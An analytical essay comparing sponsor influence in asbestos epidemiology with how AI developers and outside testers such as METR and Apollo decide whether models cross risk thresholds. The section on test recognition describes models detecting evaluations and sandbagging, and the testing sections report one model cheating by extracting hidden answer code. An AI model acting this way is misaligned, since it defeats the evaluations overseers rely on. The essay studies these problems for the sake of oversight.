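This was a much better design than Braun and Walmer's. The researchers chose men by year of birth, from 1891 to 1920, and included those who had already left. They followed the men into old age, which made a difference to the results. They lost track of 1,138 men, almost all of whom had worked for only a month or two before 1935. *Cancer Mortality in Chinese Chrysotile Asbestos Miners* reports that lung cancer deaths in the Quebec group were 40% higher than expected from 1976 to 1988. Braun and Walmer's study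 would most likely have missed an excess of that size. The 40% figure is also an average that includes men who had worked in the industry for as little as a month.

The argument is mostly about mesothelioma and low doses. McDonald (1997), in *Mesothelioma in Quebec*, attributed the differences in risk largely to amphiboles, a family of asbestos minerals that last far longer in the lungs than chrysotile. One amphibole, tremolite, contaminates some Quebec ore. On this view, tremolite rather than chrysotile itself caused much of the mesothelioma in miners.

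Egilman, Fehnel and Bohme (2003), in *Exposing the "myth" of ABC, 'anything But Chrysotile'*, accused the McGill group of manipulating data and using unsound methods to support the idea that chrysotile was "essentially innocuous". Their case against the tremolite theory is partly about latency. McDonald's group had found nearly all the mesotheliomas among men from the central mines at Thetford, where they said tremolite was common, and very few at the outlying mines. But Egilman and colleagues pointed out in the earlier draft that, by the group's own account, most outlying mines had opened too recently for mesothelioma to develop. The older mines would therefore show more cancer even if the ore was identical.

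The McGill group also had direct measurements from the lungs of 83 dead miners. Tremolite concentrations were more than four times as high in men from the central mines as in men from the outlying ones. The men from both areas had worked for about the same length of time, so latency does not easily explain the difference. Egilman and colleagues replied that the published study the McGill group usually cited did not contain these figures, and that its lead author, Sebastien, had not compared mines. They added that nobody had named the mines in each category. Without those names, other researchers cannot check the result.

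The second dispute concerns a 1998 paper on lung cancer. The McGill group sorted the men's working years into categories by dustiness and estimated the effect of each category. Some estimates were negative, which implied that dust protected against cancer. The researchers merged the dustiest relevant category with its neighbour and recalculated, repeating this until no estimate was negative or only the lowest category's was. They then treated the lowest category as having no effect.

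The researchers chose their merged categories after seeing the results, so their paper is poor evidence for any particular safe level of dust. RightOnCanada's *McGill's dismissal of complaints alleging improprieties in its asbestos industry funded research* (2013), a letter by Egilman and two other critics, goes too far in describing the merging as deleting data until asbestos looked innocuous. The researchers described the procedure in an appendix and admitted that some of it was arbitrary, and replacing an apparent benefit with no effect does not make asbestos look safer.

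Any such level also depends on old dust measurements, which counted all particles, not just asbestos fibres. *Updates on exposure estimation for the Québec cohort of chrysotile miners* (Case, Korchevskiy and Korchevskiy, 2025) defends the continued use of the cohort, which the US Environmental Protection Agency leaves out of its risk estimates. But the paper's figure for the men's average lifetime exposure is 529 or 979 units, depending on the equation used to convert particles to fibres. If the higher figure is correct, each unit of exposure was about half as dangerous as the lower figure suggests.

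McGill examined the complaints in 2012, after a television documentary about the funding, which totalled nearly one million dollars according to The McGill Daily's *McGill stands by asbestos research*. McGill University's *Report finds no evidence of research misconduct* (2012) announced that the university's research integrity officer, Abraham Fuks, had found no sign that the sponsors influenced the analysis or conclusions. In his report, which Schachtman Law's *Egilman's Allegations Against McDonald and His Epidemiologic Research Are Baseless* quotes at length, Fuks noted that McDonald's earliest papers had reported excess lung cancer, which the companies could not have welcomed, and that other groups had since confirmed the differences between fibre types. Fuks also wrote that the companies had hoped the research would vindicate them and had tried to misuse it afterwards.

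The critics replied that Fuks worked for the accused university and could not obtain the original data. They also reported that only 14 of 36 papers from the project acknowledged the mining association's money, while another 14 named no source of funds. According to the minutes of a 1966 meeting that approved McDonald's proposal, the association's members said they would rather run the research themselves than let it "fall in the hands of the Government". The minutes are good evidence of what the members wanted, but they do not show that the members controlled McDonald's work. Both sides also had links to litigation, since McDonald testified for asbestos companies and Egilman has testified for workers and for companies.

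The finding of excess lung cancer is the easiest to trust because it went against the sponsors' interests. The claim that chrysotile is nearly harmless at low doses was very valuable to them, and it depends on the parts of the work that outsiders have found hardest to check.

### Does a sponsor's money usually change the result?

A handful of asbestos studies cannot show whether company-funded research generally tends to favour the sponsor, but medicine has enough studies to compare. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined surveys of drug and medical device studies. Company-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often than other studies, and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often.

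Yet the company studies did about as well as the rest on standard checks of quality, and better on keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. These checks cover how well researchers carried out a study, and are less good at detecting a weak rival treatment, a convenient choice of patients or unpublished results. Some of the gap may also not be bias, because companies may be good at picking drugs that work before paying for expensive trials. And asbestos companies were testing for harm, where a small or short study tends to favour the sponsor by finding nothing, whereas finding nothing in a trial of whether a drug works usually hurts the company.

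Asbestos companies kept paying for research long after the link between asbestos and the main diseases was beyond dispute. *Dear Dr. Gardner*, a letter by industry critics, claims that companies have spent more than $50 million on studies meant to show that their products contained no amphiboles.

Georgia-Pacific had sold a wallboard joint compound that contained chrysotile asbestos. From 2005, while defending lawsuits over the compound, the company paid for a series of scientific papers. In 2013 a New York appeals court ordered it to give a judge internal documents about them. The court noted that one of the company's lawyers had been involved in reviewing manuscripts before publication, which the papers did not disclose. In one experiment, rats breathed chrysotile and joint-compound dust for five days, and researchers examined their lungs over the following year. This was a sensible way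 to measure how quickly lungs clear chrysotile, but it could not show whether a builder who had sanded the compound for years would develop mesothelioma.

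## How do AI developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold?

Like epidemiologists, people who test AI models can settle a result in advance through the choices they make, such as which tasks to set, which tools to give the model and how many attempts to allow. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe how each company gets from a harm it fears to a decision. At nearly every step, someone has to make a judgment that can't be based on test scores alone.

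The frameworks change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has changed less, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of the company's approach. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026.

### Naming a danger and writing the threshold

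OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A danger that nobody can yet measure goes on a second list, for research, however serious it is.

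In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its main list because it did not fit these criteria. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unconvincing and pointed to the old framework's most serious level for persuasion, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. The first concerns helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The second concerns new kinds of weapon, and a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of the few experts the team would otherwise have to recruit. The third covers AI systems that a company relies on so heavily that the systems could plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage. The fourth concerns automated research.

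Cyberattacks are not among the four. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz called this omission odd, but acknowledged an argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public in 2026 because of the model's cyber abilities. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of notes on that model's system card, this was a separate judgment that the policy did not require.

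The most detailed threshold, for automated research, is crossed if a model could replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a model's effective scale grows by a factor of 9, so two years' progress in one would be a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic compares the current speed with the speed it would have expected and with the fastest speed it sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. This test is more precise than "significantly help", but somebody still has to choose how to measure progress and which years count as normal.

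### Choosing tests and bringing out ability

Testers cannot stage a terrorist attack to see whether a model would help, so they have to rely on substitute tests. OpenAI starts with automated tests, which are easy enough to repeat on each new model, then does slower work such as trials with human participants. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests, which are meant to detect danger before a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a wider assessment built around these tests. In April 2026, the company also added "tracked capability levels" to its framework in some areas, alongside its existing critical levels.

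A developer can also skip part of the assessment by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. In July 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very little risk from misalignment (pursuing goals its developer did not intend). Anthropic noted that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and found no new warning signs in it. This approach is sensible if dangerous abilities rise and fall with general ability, but any mistake about the first model carries over to the second.

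Once the testers have chosen a task, they have to get the model's best performance on it, which is called elicitation. They may use a version that has not learned to refuse dangerous requests, give it software tools, try many prompts or train it further on similar tasks. These steps matter because someone who stole the model could do the same. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared covered elicitation. Testers have a few weeks for this work before a release, and users then have months to discover better methods.

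### What attempts and trials can hide

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of completing a task in a single attempt. If attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | One attempt | Ten attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

If a developer becomes concerned when a model can complete half the test tasks, a model that succeeds on 20% of attempts looks safe when allowed one attempt per task and dangerous when allowed ten. Whoever sets the limit on attempts can therefore decide the result without changing the model.

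Ten attempts do not always help this much. If a model averages 20% because it always completes one task in five and never completes the others, it will still complete only 20% of the tasks after ten attempts. Testers can detect this only by looking at the results for each task. Extra attempts also help an attacker only if he can recognise a success. Someone breaking into a computer knows at once when it has worked, but someone with ten plans for a biological experiment may not know which of them is sound.

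Repeated failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model fails all 30 trials of a task, its true success rate could still be almost 10%. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which 30 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 9.5%

An attacker who made 20 attempts with a model at that limit would succeed at least once about 86% of the time. To bring the limit down to 1%, testers would need 299 failures in a row, which is practical for an automated test but hardly possible when each trial takes a team of biologists two days.

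### Turning scores into a judgment

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 for help with new biological weapons included an exercise of this slower kind. Mowshowitz quotes the results from the system card. Teams used the model on a scenario about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements, and experts graded their reports. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours on their own.

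These figures suggest a large effect, but other results suggest otherwise. No report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant, and it overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Some teams had trouble with the software they used to access the model, so a better-run exercise might have produced higher scores.

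Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what score would have changed the decision, and doubted that this method would catch a dangerous model in time. Anthropic's policy does little to answer that question, since the company says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument instead, and admits that developers may disagree about what a good one looks like.

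### Who makes the final decision

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report, which other employees criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. In late 2026 these were Dario Amodei and Sam McCandlish, both co-founders. The policy bars outside reviewers, but not the two people who decide, from having a financial interest in Anthropic.

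They send their decision to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to represent the public interest and helps choose the board. They normally do this after approving the report. The board and the trust must approve it themselves only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the world risky anyway. The trust can also demand an outside review. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, which makes it harder for two people to hide a problem.

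At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, accepts or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The board's power to overrule is clearer than what Anthropic's policy provides, but directors can use it only if they know enough to disagree.

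According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, Google's internal decision-making body must approve a safety case before a broad release. A safety case is a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's latest version, describes that version as an improvement overall but criticizes its new governance section as thin and its accountability to outsiders as limited. Any reversal of the internal body's decision would probably have to come from within Google.

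### Stronger safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with request filters and protection against theft that it had never used before. It added them because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, as it had for every earlier model. It had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

Part of the evidence came from a trial described in Claude Opus 4's system card. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored 42%, or 1.7 times the internet-only score. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under its older safeguards.

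Nobody knows how much a higher-scoring plan would help someone make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic therefore had to rely partly on judgment in drawing a line between 1.7 and 2.5, though it had other tests to consider. It also had a practical reason to act early, because it could improve the filters and reduce the number of harmless questions they blocked before it was sure it needed them.

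The asbestos companies had deleted the mouse results, citing their weakness as a reason. Anthropic published an uncertain result and took burdensome precautions because of it. In 2026, OpenAI reasoned in much the same way about Astra and cyberattacks.

### A threshold ruled out by a staff survey

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Most of its automated tests no longer helped, because the model scored near the maximum on them. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of modest improvements to its tools.

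Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with this evidence. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic could say at most that the other 15 thought it unlikely. METR expected the company to correct this. The lowest answer available was also a chance of "less than 50%", so the survey would have looked just as unanimous if all 15 had put the chance at 40%.

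Anthropic followed up only with employees who gave worrying answers, so correcting misreadings of the question could only make the model look less capable. METR had no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Staff could also tell from the survey's title and wording that the company was trying to rule the threshold in or out, and the questions covered abilities "we don't expect to see".

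METR doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work at all. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of science after months of public use. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but readers could not have known that from its main evidence.

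### On the edge of "double"

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had replaced the question about entry-level researchers with the one about doubled progress. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version that METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

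METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the early warning threshold.

METR also estimated the rate of improvement from a composite of many benchmark scores. In its main analysis, Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic had also made relatively slow progress before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. Reasonable analysts could therefore disagree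 about whether the company had crossed its own threshold.

METR tentatively estimated that AI help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress rose by 90%, AI would be responsible for about 72 percentage points of that rise. The policy requires only that AI could plausibly be a substantial cause, and on METR's estimate that condition is easily met. The dispute is over whether the rate of progress has doubled or soon will, since the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects.

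In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz objected strongly, citing METR's estimate from a few days before. Crossing the threshold would have made an outside review compulsory if the public risk report left out important information. Anthropic had already given METR access for a review, so the immediate practical difference was small.

The measurements may get worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models, concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Staff opinion remains a poor substitute for measurement. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

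### Thresholds and promises that changed

The threshold for automated research changed while models were approaching it. Under Anthropic's older policy, a model crossed an important threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which is why the survey asked about that. In the spring of 2026, the test was whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. By July, the policy contained the longer definition, with two ways to meet it and conditions about speed and cause.

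Replacing a whole research staff is harder than replacing one junior member of it, so in that respect Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach. But the new wording also covers a danger that the old question about entry-level jobs could miss. METR had criticised the February report for assuming that only full automation mattered, when AI that ran all the experiments under human direction could still speed up progress enormously. The new wording is probably better, but the timing of the change is a problem because a company that knows roughly how capable its models are can tell which wording they will satisfy. The McGill researchers created a similar problem when they merged their dust categories after seeing the results.

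GovAI explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 also ended that unconditional commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

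The argument is reasonable up to a point, since one company's pause cannot make its rivals' models safe. But accepting it removes a protection just when keeping it would be hardest, and any competitor could make the same argument. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It warns that it will often lack the information to know whether that is the case.

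OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so a dangerous ability alone did not prevent a release. The new framework allows OpenAI to release a model with "high" capability if the safeguards are good enough. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) adds that the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

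*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published at the time, praised the new version for its clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. It objected that the framework mostly did not specify how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, so it committed the company to little.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these decisions rely on a model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere. A model may be able to recognize a test, because test questions often look artificial and its training data may include descriptions of similar tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

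Recognition affects tests of behaviour most directly. Suppose a model would act harmfully in 2% of real situations, recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Testers will then see harmful behaviour in only 0.2% of their tests:

2% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2%

Running more tests of the same kind would not correct this. It would only measure the wrong figure more precisely.

A model could also distort a test of ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework lists it among the risks for further research. If a model could complete 60% of a set of tasks but deliberately failed half of those, it would score 30% and might appear to be below a threshold. Testers who use better prompts to elicit an ability assume that the model is trying to succeed. Further training on the tasks can help, because rewarding success makes an ability harder to hide.

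Other partial remedies are to build tests from real work so that they look less artificial, to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and to examine its internal activity for signs that it has recognised the test. The system card for Mythos 5.2 has sections on whether the model mentions being graded and on its ability to evade oversight. But a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it, so a lack of such comments is weak evidence that it did not.

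In July 2026 Anthropic rated Fable 5's alignment risk "very low". In November it rated Mythos 5.2's risk "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. Anthropic also anticipates a harder problem in its policy. AI systems may come to do much of the research and analysis behind the company's risk assessments. Anthropic recommends that developers who reach that point consider whether the AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

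## What can outside testers see, and what may they publish?

In November 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. METR relied on internal data that Anthropic had chosen to share. Most of what the public learns about unreleased models comes from their developers or from outsiders the developers have given access.

### Who the testers are and who pays them

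METR is a nonprofit funded by donations. According to its fundraising page, it cannot accept money from developers' employees or at their direction. It does accept free access to models and free tokens, the short pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for use. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI assessing the company's models. The two organisations had already done joint research on preventing scheming, so Apollo will be judging a company it has worked with closely.

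Developers also use specialists, such as SecureBio for biological risks and Irregular for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or free use of its models, and that some decline. No payment depends on the results, but a firm that hopes to be hired again may still prefer not to upset its client.

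Independent testers can be hard to tell from contractors. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity, is producing findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire had refused.

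The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and does not need developers' money. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argued that outside testers often have legitimacy because they are independent and free of conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test. It also warned that the science was too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was about to get a new director in April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Governments have their own interests, such as helping their AI industries compete, but they do not earn money from selling a particular model.

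Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some critics have also attacked testers for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophes caused by AI. A tester whose supporters expect danger could be too ready to find it. Selikoff's help from a union raised a similar concern. In both cases, the remedy is to publish enough of the evidence for others to check.

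### Five kinds of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to test it. Testers may get some or all of the following.

| Access | What it adds | What testers may still miss |
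|---|---|---|
| The public product | Anyone can check the developer's claims | Abilities that safeguards hide, and any danger before release |
| An early version | A warning before release | Changes the developer makes afterwards |
| A version without safeguards | A better view of what the model could do for an attacker | Abilities that need better prompts or tools |
| The model's written reasoning | Signs of cheating, refusal or deliberate failure | Anything the model does not write down |
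| Company records | A check on the developer's own tests and monitoring | Whatever the developer does not share |

Charnock and colleagues use *black-box* access to mean that testers can only send requests and read the replies. *Grey-box* access lets them see some of the model's internal workings or train it further, and *white-box* access lets them examine and change all of its internal workings.

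The difference matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. A black-box tester would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. But a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a grey-box tester may be able to read those probabilities. If the answer consists of three tokens with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2%, its overall probability is:

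0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Real answers are longer and can be worded in many ways, so testers can rarely get an exact figure this easily. But they can still learn about rare answers without waiting for one to appear.

Reading a model's reasoning can also change how testers interpret a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these runs and in none of the comparison runs. Testers who saw only the answers would have missed this reason to be cautious about the result.

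Even with good access, outside testers may not get a clear result. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

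METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research, in part because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR had unusually good access for an outside tester, but it relied partly on the developer's own results.

Testers also rely on the developer's honesty. In 2025 OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). But in a review of one of Anthropic's early risk reports, METR acknowledged that it had to assume the company gave many of its answers in good faith. It did not think its methods would work if a developer was trying to manipulate the review.

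### Days instead of weeks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that testers often had much less time, and that Apollo Research and the UK institute had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK institute estimates that even its lightest, automated checks take one to two weeks, including the time staff need to review the results and write them up. Its most thorough tests can take several weeks.

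In July 2026, some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they were now getting days instead of weeks to test a model. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the connection's usage limits prevented large tests. At one attempt a minute, the 30,000 attempts in the earlier example would take about three weeks. A tester with one week would have about a 64% chance of seeing the dangerous answer.

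Usage limits also lower scores on long tasks, so a tester who runs out of tokens early has measured only the minimum that the model can do. OpenAI's playbook cites a UK institute test of cyberattack ability in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit.

Better tests also cost money. A company asked the evaluation firm EquiStamp to build a harder test of whether models could exploit unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

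Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thought these problems arose because developers give access voluntarily. As a result, he told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan did not accuse anyone of softening a finding, but testers have a reason to avoid offending a developer that can refuse them access next time.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons not to show outsiders everything. A detailed account of a model's safeguards could help someone get around them, and the token probabilities that help testers can also reveal the model's size and design to competitors. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting what each tester can see, and recording what testers do.

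The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, argued in 2025 that outside assessments should supplement internal ones, not replace them, because a company's own staff know its systems best. It recommended giving testers only the information they need. It also noted that few organisations could do this work well and that nobody had settled how to fund them.

Outsiders can sometimes do more by checking a developer's method than by repeating its tests. OpenAI tested how dangerous its gpt-oss models could become if attackers trained them further. The experiments were too large for most outside testers to run, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead. It changed some of the methods in response and published its reasons for rejecting the other suggestions. Readers could see where OpenAI and the reviewers had disagreed, although OpenAI still ran the experiments itself.

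In its playbook, OpenAI sensibly asks outside testers to state which claim they are testing, which tools and budget they used, and how they checked whether the model cheated or failed on purpose. It also counts a low score as a measurement failure if a poor setup or small budget kept the model from showing what it could do. By that standard, developers share the blame when their own deadlines and usage limits cause the low score.

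### What the contracts allow

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in November 2025. Testers may use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but they must first submit it to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". Both the work and the terms of the agreement count as confidential. In some cases OpenAI "licenses back" to testers the right to use their own work, which implies that OpenAI owns it.

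This is close to the 1936 agreement, under which the asbestos companies owned Saranac's results and had to approve any manuscript. But OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, whereas the asbestos companies kept the right to decide whether to publish at all. The excerpts also make an exception for results from a version OpenAI has released to the public. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

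Still, the quoted clause does not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval. "Factual accuracy" is also a broader ground for refusal than secrecy, because a company and a tester can disagree about whether a conclusion is accurate.

METR stated in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. When a reader asked about this, METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the cuts were details of the assurance checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

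METR printed the same notice in its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, in June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the later report, METR explained that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only for confidential information, and that it had not changed any conclusion because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

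As far as METR has reported, OpenAI did not use this power to change a conclusion, whereas the asbestos sponsors used theirs to insist on removing the tumour findings. There was still a risk in METR's case, because the contract gave OpenAI more power than the informal understanding did, and a company is most likely to invoke its contract when a finding is very damaging.

### Secrets and conclusions

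By late 2026 some testers had negotiated clearer terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose any removals and whether important findings depended on the missing material. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms for a six-week project due to start in early December. Transluce, a nonprofit, is not accepting payment, though OpenAI is covering its computing costs.

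| Agreement | What the developer can keep out | What the tester can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR with OpenAI, June 2026 | Conclusions that depend on non-public information | Anything based only on public information |
| METR with Anthropic, November 2026 | Non-public information | That Anthropic made cuts, and whether key findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research with OpenAI, November 2026 | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect its conclusions |
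| Transluce with OpenAI, December 2026 | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR's assessment at Anthropic was a serious test of such terms. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including the unwelcome one about the threshold.

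So Anthropic controlled most of the evidence but not METR's conclusion. Readers cannot repeat METR's reasoning from the published evidence, so they have to trust its judgement. But they know that evidence is missing, and METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The 1951 Saranac article gave readers no such warning, and a footnote called it a complete survey.

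Secrets are harder to separate from conclusions when the conclusion is itself secret. For example, a tester might find that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks. That finding is confidential, but it is also what the public would want to know. A rule that protects all non-public information would let the developer stop the tester from publishing it, for a reason that sounds harmless.

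Security can also justify delaying publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before testers published them. That makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use straight away. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of such flaws but treats most bad behaviour by models separately. Keeping quiet about a model that misleads its users would do little to protect those users.

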